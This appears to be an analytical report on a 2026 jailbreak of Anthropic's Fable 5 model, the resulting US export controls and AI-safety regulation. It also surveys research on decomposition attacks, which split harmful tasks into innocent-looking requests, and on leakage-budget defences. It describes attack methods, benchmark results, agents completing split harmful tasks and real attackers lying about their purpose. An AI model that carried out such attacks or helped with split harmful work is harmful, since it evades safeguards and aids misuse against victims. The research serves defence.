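According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, although the order did not directly require it to shut the models down.

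The department's authority to issue the order is doubtful. Under US rules, a company "exports" technology to a foreign national inside the country only if it releases the technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but the essay argues that this is not enough, because the rules do not count merely potential access as a release. The department also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality.

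### How serious the jailbreak was

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, which Anthropic ranks above those of all but the most skilled human experts. Sacks therefore argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and noted that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

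Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not reached those abilities. Its staff gave the same material to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model they tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic is right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable that they couldn't get from other models.

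Katie Moussouris, a security specialist on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic showed her the report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argues that the researchers had made defensive requests and received the kind of help that defenders need every day. Repairing code and finding its flaws require the same knowledge. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. In it, Kahn reports, they disputed the idea that Fable offered a unique uplift.

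The comparison with other models is strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique. If a small model could find the same flaws, they were too easy to show whether the technique would have led Fable to harder ones. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but Anthropic had an interest in the answer, and Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The administration gave Anthropic no specifics in the letter to show that the technique would go beyond what Amazon had demonstrated.

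The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, a source told the news outlet Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon in a dispute over autonomous weapons. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes.

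### The terms on which access returned

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

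Anthropic had made one technical change, the additional filter aimed at Amazon's technique. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the order, which was prompted by the failure of the earlier safeguards.

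The new filter does not catch the technique every time, though Anthropic says that anything the model may reveal in the remaining cases is too vague to help an attacker. The government allowed Fable back on sale at the end of June knowing that the filter sometimes failed, so it did not require perfection.

Moussouris was partly wrong that nobody could fix the behaviour, since Anthropic blocked most of it within three weeks, but she was right about the side effect, as more harmless coding requests now go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can turn to foreign or downloadable models. She doesn't measure how much work the filter has delayed.

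The order affected other companies too. Officials asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the arrangement.

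### What the written rules ask for

Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what standard he had applied. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had required, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. A developer would need those answers to know whether its own model was at risk of a similar order.

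If the standard was that one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, Anthropic's warning that it "would essentially halt all new model deployments" is plausible. In the statement Davison reprints, the company said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Neither of the best-known written standards for advanced models treats one such jailbreak as sufficient grounds for withdrawal.

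Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to keeping "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, at an acceptable level. Each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable and uses them to decide whether to release a model or keep it on the market. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards before release, and report serious incidents afterwards.

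Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, and that they must keep checking whether their safeguards work. A jailbreak would be a reason to reassess the risk, but it would breach the Code's risk standard only if the remaining risk were unacceptable. That standard is weak because "acceptable" has no fixed meaning, and the company that wants to sell the model proposes the definition.

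California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include actual harm and a model deceiving its developer, but not a jailbreak that hurts nobody, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report Amazon's finding.

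The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main defence in June, that GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same, would not meet this exception. Anthropic might not have needed the exception, because the clause on expert assistance covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the clause on cyberattacks covers models that act without meaningful human oversight.

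SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break this rule by promising that its filters would never fail.

### Rules that state how much failure they tolerate

Amer and colleagues would replace absolute promises with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated adversary, and would have the rule say who reviews the errors. For the office assistant, such a rule might read:

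- In ordinary use, at most one answer in a million may reveal the safe's combination.
- A tester with one account and 1,000 attempts may have at most a 1% chance of getting it.
- The assistant may wrongly refuse at most one permitted question in 200.
- The head of security reviews every known failure and can suspend the assistant.

A rule like this would have settled several of the questions raised in June. Officials could have checked whether Amazon's researchers had used more time or skill than the stated adversary, and then measured how often their technique worked. Anthropic would have known what a repair had to achieve. The rule would also give the word "acceptable" in the European Code a specific meaning. The limit on false refusals matters because a company could otherwise meet the first two limits by blocking nearly everything, including requests from the defenders Moussouris describes.

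A rate does not measure how bad a failure is, however. Suppose that an adversary makes a fraction $\alpha$ of all uses and gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and that each success causes a loss of at least $\lambda$. Amer and colleagues show that

$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha\sigma\lambda,$$

however low the average error in ordinary use. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, who succeeds 1% of the time and does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least 10 cents per use. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed mostly about $\lambda$. Sacks thought that a success could give an attacker a cyberweapon, while Anthropic thought that it added almost nothing to what other models offered. A limit on $\sigma$ would not have resolved that, so a rule needs stricter limits for more dangerous outputs.

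Strict limits are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million independent attempts without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the attacks they tried. The rule for the office assistant doesn't cover a thief with 50 accounts or one who uses a technique nobody has thought of. A company could comply fully and still have a system that is open to a dangerous jailbreak.

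A regulator would therefore still need the power to act quickly on a failure that the rule did not foresee. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". To judge such failures, Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

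Anthropic's June 30 outline has no formula for combining the four scores and no threshold at which a government should step in. Anthropic is drafting the full version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. OpenAI was not in the initial group, which Fortune (2026) took as a possible sign of distrust between the two rivals. Companies that sell AI models have an interest in a high threshold, so someone else should set it.

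## Experiments in splitting a harmful task into harmless requests

A limit on failure rates, like the one in the sample rule for the office assistant, counts forbidden answers one at a time. An assistant that never gives a forbidden answer would meet the limit, but a thief could still open the safe by asking the four arithmetic questions about its digits. Since 2024, researchers have measured how well such mosaic prompts work on real models, using tasks that the models refuse when asked directly.

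### Fourteen answers of "yes" or "no"

Limiting the assistant to "yes" or "no" answers does not solve the problem. The thief can ask whether the combination is 5000 or higher and, if the answer is "no", ask whether it is 2500 or higher. Each question halves the remaining range, so 14 questions are enough to find one combination among 10,000 ($2^{14} = 16{,}384$). If the combination is 3852, each answer alone leaves at least 3,853 possibilities, so a filter that blocks only answers that reveal the combination on their own would correctly allow all 14.

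Glukhov and colleagues extend this to any text. Computers store text as ones and zeros, so a user who can get two different answers out of a model can let one stand for 1 and the other for 0, then ask for the text one digit at a time in separate conversations. A filter on answers alone can prevent this only by permitting a single answer. As with the encoding theorem, a filter that also reads the request might detect the code, but ordinary mosaic prompts don't need a code. The idea is older than language models. Glukhov and colleagues cite a story by Isaac Asimov in which several robots each perform a seemingly innocent act and together poison someone.

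### A capable model and a compliant one

The thief used one assistant, but an attacker can also combine two. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with a weaker model anyone could download. The frontier model refused malicious requests, while the weaker one often complied but lacked skill. Many malicious tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but malicious one, so the attacker can give the first to the frontier model and the second to the weaker model. Similarly, someone who wanted an insulting birthday poem could commission a polite one from a skilled poet and have a less talented friend change a line.

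In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 300 tasks that each called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none of the tasks and Llama 2 70B alone on 2%, but together they succeeded on 43%. When each model did both parts of the split task itself, Llama succeeded on 3.3% and Opus still on none, so the gain came from combining the two models rather than from splitting alone.

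The other pairs gained less. Working with Opus raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 24% to 50% and Mixtral 8x7B's from 25% to 31%. A person had worked out how to divide these tasks. On a second set of 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral divided each task itself, and its success rate rose from about 11% alone to 22% with Opus.

GPT-4's grading is a weak point, because Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming tasks and some of the researchers struggled to check the code without a language model's help. A separate experiment with nude images gave a similar result. The researchers graded these images by hand, without knowing how each had been made. The pair of models succeeded 14% to 54% of the time, depending on the type of image, and neither model exceeded 12% alone, so the advantage of combining models does not depend on GPT-4's judgement.

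### Questions that one model refuses and the other cannot answer

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, pointed out that newer models such as GPT-4o did not refuse the 2024 study's example tasks, so nobody would need to split them. To avoid this problem, they built a benchmark by having a language model rewrite questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if weak models usually got it wrong, a cautious model refused it, and several strong, less cautious models agreed on the answer. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology. Because the models' agreement replaced an expert's answer key, some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

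Brown and colleagues measure the strong model's contribution as

$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}},$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model gets right alone. In the main test, the weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which did little better than guess. It divided each question into smaller ones, sent them separately to the strong model and chose an answer on the basis of the replies. The researchers also trained it to divide questions better, using 700 harmless examples. For comparison, they tried several jailbreaks, including Crescendo, which leads a model towards a forbidden answer over several turns of a conversation. Each method could call the strong model 12 times per question.

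| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Split, before extra training | Split, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most against the models that refused most often. Gemini answered most of the questions directly, and Crescendo worked slightly better than splitting on that model.

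The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% for GPT-5 overstates what the attacker gained, because refusals count as wrong answers and guessing on four-choice questions would get about 25% right. Compared with a weak model that guesses, GPT-5 added about 25 percentage points, which is still substantial. On ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer, splitting made the results worse. The attack therefore seems to work by avoiding refusals rather than by helping the models reason.

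The pieces were also hard for a filter to recognise. Brown and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, a small filter, pieces of the dangerous questions and pieces of ordinary WMDP questions. Given one of each, it rated the piece of a dangerous question as more suspicious about 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For jailbreaks the figure was 71%. Training the filter on examples of both attacks raised these figures to 76% and 89%, so the pieces contained some evidence of their origin, but less than the jailbreaks did.

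### Harmful work in harmless steps

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful work, whereas multiple-choice questions test whether an attacker can find information. Its benchmark, DecompBench, places an agent in a simulated company with real software, including a database, a chat service and shared file storage. The benchmark's 253 tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including data theft and financial crime.

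To make the tasks divisible, the researchers listed 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 templates in which each harmful result requires several dependent steps. GPT-4o then split each finished task into three to nine instructions, six on average. The agent received them one at a time, and the researchers cleared its conversation history after each. Its changes to the company's files and databases remained, so later instructions could build on earlier work.

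Three filters not used to build the benchmark each classified about 97% of the instructions as harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 gave the same labels as the filters at least 94% of the time. If a filter flagged the remaining 3% independently of one another, about one six-step task in six would contain at least one flagged instruction. The filters also classified each instruction without seeing the rest of the task, so the results show only that the wording looked harmless, not that the step was harmless.

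Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents. Six of them, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks arrived in pieces, these six refused a step in 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks and completed between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was less cautious even with whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32% when they were split. A task counted as a success only if the agent passed every check, so the attack success rate excludes partial progress, which a measure of leaked information could include. About three-quarters of the checks were fixed rules about the state of the company's systems.

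In 68% to 97% of failures on split tasks, depending on the agent, the agent refused no step but failed to do the work. A more competent agent could therefore be easier to misuse in this way, even with the same safeguards. However, GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attributed to overthinking.

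As a control, the team gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model that had been modified not to refuse. It attempted every task but completed none, so the tasks were too hard for that model. A stronger downloadable model might complete them without help. One of the six cautious agents ran on GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, but the benchmark does not measure what GLM-5.3 could do with its refusals removed.

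### Splitting and multi-turn jailbreaks

Crescendo and a decomposition attack can both use a series of innocent-looking requests, but they pose different problems for a filter. Suppose a thief chats with the office assistant about locks, then about this safe, and finally persuades it to say "3852". An exact filter would block that last answer because it breaks the policy. If the thief instead worked out the code from 14 answers of "yes" or "no", the same filter would pass them all. Better detection of forbidden answers can therefore defeat a multi-turn jailbreak like Crescendo, but not a decomposition attack in which the user never receives a forbidden answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk from combining models would remain even if nobody could jailbreak the stronger one.

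Kothamasu and colleagues compared their benchmark with MT-AgentRisk, which spreads a harmful task over several turns of one conversation. Agents refused 7.4% to 24.4% of the MT-AgentRisk tasks, but only 1.8% to 6.2% of the tasks in the researchers' own benchmark. The researchers suggest that agents refused less often because the steps in their benchmark contain fewer signs of the harmful purpose. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the conversation format may not explain the whole gap.

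The effect of splitting a task can also be confused with the effect of a cover story. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models gave more help with "benign" decomposition than with openly malicious requests. But both versions divided the crime into the same stages and asked for the same information. In one, the user admitted to planning a crime, and in the other, the user claimed an innocent purpose such as research, so the difference in help measures the effect of the stated purpose, not of splitting.

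### What the attacker has to supply

A mosaic prompt, which splits a harmful task into harmless requests, works only if the user knows how to combine the answers. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the harmless example of a robot builder who asks separately about batteries, motors and sensors, and then has to fit the answers together. An attacker with comparable expertise may need little help.

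A person planned the division in the 2024 experiment with flawed code, so it does not answer this objection. Brown and colleagues come closer to answering it, because a model that could not answer the questions did both the splitting and the reassembly. But that model only had to choose from a list of possible answers, which is easier than writing a plan. DecompBench shows that a capable model can supply the plan when the steps change a company's systems directly and nothing has to be reassembled. GPT-4o saw only the task and a description of those systems. Salem (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, found that the planner's skill matters. With GPT-5.5's help, a larger local model completed 8 of 14 cybersecurity exercises that it had failed alone, while a smaller one completed 2 of 21.

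A more capable answering model may partly make up for a weak attacker. Liao and colleagues had one model divide each of 600 harmful aims into five questions, and varied only the model that answered them. Within two families of models, a panel of AI judges often found the larger models' recombined answers more useful. Partial refusals did not always help, since GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model tested, and its recombined answers were still among the more useful.

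Liao and colleagues also offer a theorem about why scale might matter:

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta_n}{2}}.$$

Here $R$ is the probability that $k$ answers from the model combine into something forbidden. $R^*$ is the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly, and $\Delta_n$ measures how far the real model's answers depart from that ideal. If $R^*$ is high and $\Delta_n$ shrinks towards zero as models grow, $R$ must become high too. The formula is of little use for long answers, because $\Delta_n$ adds up over every token. A gap of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens gives $\Delta_n = 5$, and with five answers the right-hand side is about 3.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 3.5 places no limit on $R$, and the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

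### Tasks with a dangerous step

Some tasks may have a step that looks dangerous however the attacker words it, and a filter could stop the whole task by blocking that step. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions, so it still treated many of the pieces as suspicious. Jones and colleagues show that an attacker can get around this when the dangerous step is easy, by having a weaker model do it. They do not show that an attacker can complete a step that is both dangerous and too hard for the weaker model.

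DecompBench doesn't measure how common such steps are. It uses tasks selected to divide neatly, so its success rate of 43% to 68% is not an estimate for harmful tasks in general.

A company could also block the individual requests that look harmless, but legitimate users make them too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes the resulting choice between refusing a harmless user and possibly giving an attacker a necessary piece. For this reason, some proposed defences consider earlier requests.

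### From benchmark scores to real attacks

None of the three main experiments measured harm to a real victim. GPT-4 judged most of the results in the first, the second used multiple-choice questions, and the simulated company in DecompBench had no security staff to notice an intruder. A high score also matters less if the attacker has another source of help. When Brown and colleagues replaced their weak model with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger downloadable model, it scored 73% alone and 73% with GPT-5's help. This suggests that an attacker with a good enough model of their own gains little from splitting the task, although the comparison somewhat favours Qwen3 because a Qwen3 model had helped set the answer key.

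The fraud study by Mai and colleagues also found that models gave limited practical help. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, worked with law enforcement experts to write 12 prompts for each scenario and graded the answers on a six-point scale. Claiming an innocent purpose raised the score for usable material by 0.86 points on average. Yet 88.5% of all answers, with or without this claim, were refusals or contained only generic information. The prompts did not adapt to the model's replies, and the team did not try advanced jailbreaks, so a persistent criminal might do better.

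Real attackers do split tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers gave Claude small tasks that seemed innocent without revealing their purpose, and succeeded against a few of the targets. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that researchers at the security group Cisco Talos found the same tactic in attackers' prompt logs. In both cases the attackers also lied. Those in the espionage campaign told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm, and those in the logs claimed to own the systems they were targeting. These cases therefore can't show how much splitting would achieve without the lies.

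## A proposed limit on what all the answers reveal together

The group that described mosaic prompts in 2023 later proposed measuring what someone learns from all the answers together, instead of judging each answer separately. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) would limit how much surer of a forbidden conclusion those answers can make someone. It calls a person who uses mosaic prompts an inferential adversary, because they infer the conclusion from the model's answers, whereas a security adversary, such as someone using a jailbreak, tries to make the model state it outright. The idea of such a limit comes from research on database privacy, which had already faced the same problem.

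### How harmless facts identify people

Organisations once tried to protect the people in a database by deleting their names. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, describes medical records from Massachusetts that had no names but kept each patient's birth date, sex and postcode. Linking them with the voter register was enough to identify the governor's records. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, used public ratings on another website to identify some of the 500,000 Netflix subscribers whose film ratings had been released without names.

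A database that answers only questions about large groups can still reveal facts about one person. In Dwork's example, someone asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two totals shows whether X has it. The database's owner could check each question against all the earlier ones and refuse the second, but in general this takes too much computation, and a refusal can itself reveal information.

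Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, showed that separately anonymised databases can also combine to expose people. They noted that one approach, differential privacy, provably resists this. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, had proposed it as a limit on the extra risk that a person takes by being in a database. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. A program $K$ that adds some randomness to its outputs is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

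$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D') \in S].$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, every output is almost as likely without the person's record as with it, so it reveals little about them.

An old survey technique shows how the limits add up. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. Someone whose true answer is "yes" then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$. After two questions, the ratio for a pair of "yes" answers is 9/16 to 1/16, or 9. Since $\ln 9$ is twice $\ln 3$, the limit has doubled. The owner can therefore fix a total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out.

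### Measuring how much surer someone has become

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a similar total for forbidden knowledge. Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that a person assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

$$L = p_{\text{after}} \ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

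If someone starts with a blind guess among four options and ends up 90% sure, their confidence rises from 0.25 to 0.9, so the leakage is $0.9 \times \ln 3.6$, or about 1.15. If they were 90% sure all along, the leakage is zero.

The first factor, $p_{\text{after}}$, is included because the ratio alone can mislead. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but only the first leaves the person nearly certain. After the second, they still have almost no idea. Multiplying by $p_{\text{after}}$ gives a leakage of about 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

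For the thief who asked the office assistant four arithmetic questions about the safe, the running total looks like this:

| Answers received | Combinations still possible | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | 9.21 |

Most of the increase in the total comes late. After three answers, the total is less than a tenth of its final value, even though the thief has only eight combinations left to try. The measure is therefore better suited to cases where a wrong guess wastes a lot of time or money, such as a laboratory procedure that takes weeks, than to cases where guessing again is quick and easy.

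### Splitting questions compared with a jailbreak

To test the measure, Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so they could read an attacking model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the four options. The attackers were two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the target was the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The team chose 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 classed as unsafe. They protected the target with the same filter and a jailbreak detector.

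The attacker wrote three smaller questions, read the replies, wrote three more and then answered the original question. For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt until the target gives a clear answer. PAIR had the same limit on requests.

| Attacker and method | Mean leakage, biology | Mean leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
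|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, splitting | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama, splitting | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as seems likely, a leakage of 0.95 means going from a blind guess to about 81% confidence, and 0.43 means going to about 55%. Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.32$). Splitting also set off the filters less often. When Llama split biology questions, the filters raised about one flag for every 33 attacks, so a company that closes accounts after repeated flags would have been slow to notice.

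*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, repeated the comparison with 744 questions, four targets and an extra filter, and splitting again did better. One target was a Llama model after unlearning, which had cut its score on the whole benchmark from 66% to 38%. Splitting still worked against it, which suggests that the unlearning had left many of the component facts in place. However, the team had reused settings from a different model instead of tuning them, and the target still scored 44% in biology, so this was not a test of unlearning at its best.

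The conference version describes some "splits" in which the attacker only repeated the original question without the four options. If such a question got past the filter, the leakage shows a gap in the filter rather than the power of combining answers. The experiment also measured leakage against what the attacker knew unaided, so it does not show uplift over other sources, such as a textbook, which might have helped as much.

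These results are for models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on current ones. When Brown and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, they counted correct answers and did not measure changes in confidence. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) studied a different kind of leakage, which is how much each response reveals to an attacker about whether an attack is succeeding. In tests on seven models, doubling this leakage roughly halved the number of queries an adaptive attacker needed. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) analyses an adversary who uses a model's harmless outputs to infer a secret in its instructions. Both papers support treating leakage as cumulative across queries, but neither measures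 how much hazardous knowledge a person gains.

### A budget for every answer

A guarantee has to cover answers that the model has not yet given, so Glukhov and colleagues use expected leakage. This is an average over the answers a person might receive, weighted by how likely that person thinks each one is. If a question has several forbidden answers, the leakage adds up over all of them. Their proposed safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single answer at or below a limit, $\varepsilon$. They then state a theorem about $k$ answers:

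$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j.$$

The first term is the sum of the separate limits. $D_j$ measures how much answer $j$ depends on the earlier answers once the secret is fixed.

To see why the second term is necessary, suppose the assistant gives a random digit in one answer. In another, it adds that digit to the first digit of the combination and gives only the last digit of the sum. Each answer by itself is a random digit and reveals nothing, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. Subtracting the first answer from the second, modulo 10, reveals the first digit of the combination, and $D_2$ accounts for the whole leak. If the secret determines every answer, as it does for the thief's arithmetic questions, each $D_j$ is zero.

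Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simple mechanism that meets the limit. It returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and an empty reply otherwise, where

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}}, 1\right)$$

and $L_{\max}$ is the expected leakage of the most revealing answer. Suppose a company sets a total budget of 0.1 for 100 questions, which leaves 0.001 for each. If the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit, then $t = 0.001$, and the assistant answers once in a thousand times. This applies even to questions about soup, because the most revealing question sets $t$ for all of them. The company could set $t$ separately for each question and answer the harmless ones every time, but then it would have to estimate the leakage of every question that anyone asks.

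The budget limits only how much is revealed on average, so it still allows rare but complete disclosures. A thief who asks the most revealing question 100 times has about a 9.5% chance of getting at least one full answer. Dwork objects to a similar practice in databases, publishing a few randomly chosen records in full, because it protects most people each time but always exposes someone. Differential privacy rules this out because its limit applies to every possible output, however rare.

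### Two answers that leak more than the theorem allows

The theorem is also false as stated. Take a cash box with one dial, numbered 1 to 9, and let the forbidden conclusion be that the setting is 5. The thief thinks all nine numbers equally likely, and the assistant will answer only two questions:

1. Is the number 5 or lower?
2. Is the number 5 or higher?

A "yes" to either question leaves five numbers, a leakage of $0.2 \times \ln 1.8$, or about 0.12. The thief expects a "yes" with probability 5/9, so the expected leakage of each question is about 0.065. The dial's setting determines both answers, so $D_2$ is zero and the theorem limits the pair's expected leakage to 0.13. But two "yes" answers leave only the number 5, a leakage of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The thief expects this with probability 1/9, so the pair's expected leakage is about 0.24.

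The error is in the last step of the proof, which adds up terms for the forbidden conclusions alone but treats the result as covering every conclusion. One repair is to use ordinary mutual information, which counts everything the person learns about the question. The bound then holds, but learning that a forbidden conclusion is wrong would also count toward the limit. Glukhov and colleagues chose their measure to avoid that.

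Another repair is to require that $\varepsilon$ hold for every belief that a person could reach while asking questions. Once the thief knows that the number is 5 or lower, the expected leakage of the second question is 0.32, not 0.065. With $\varepsilon = 0.32$, the bound for two questions is 0.64, which is true but much looser. This repair also covers the attack in the paper's own experiment, where the attacker wrote the last three questions after reading the first three replies. The published theorem does not cover that attack, because it applies only to questions that the attacker fixes in advance.

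### What legitimate users lose

If an empty reply is worthless, the randomised mechanism cuts the assistant's usefulness to a fraction $t$ of what it was, or a thousandth in the example. This is a very simple design, and better ones may exist. In databases, the coin-flipping survey produces a total whose typical error grows with the square root of the number of respondents. Dwork shows that adding noise to the final total instead gives the same privacy with an error of about 1.3 people, however large the survey. Noise is harder to use on a language model's answers than on a total, because a small error can make an answer useless, such as one wrong digit in the combination to a safe.

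A second theorem covers every mechanism that keeps to the limit. Let $U$ be the amount that a legitimate user expects to learn about their own question from one answer. For any forbidden question,

$$U \le \varepsilon + V + W.$$

Here $V$ is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the forbidden question would still be about the answer to the user's question, and $W$ is how much the assistant's reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

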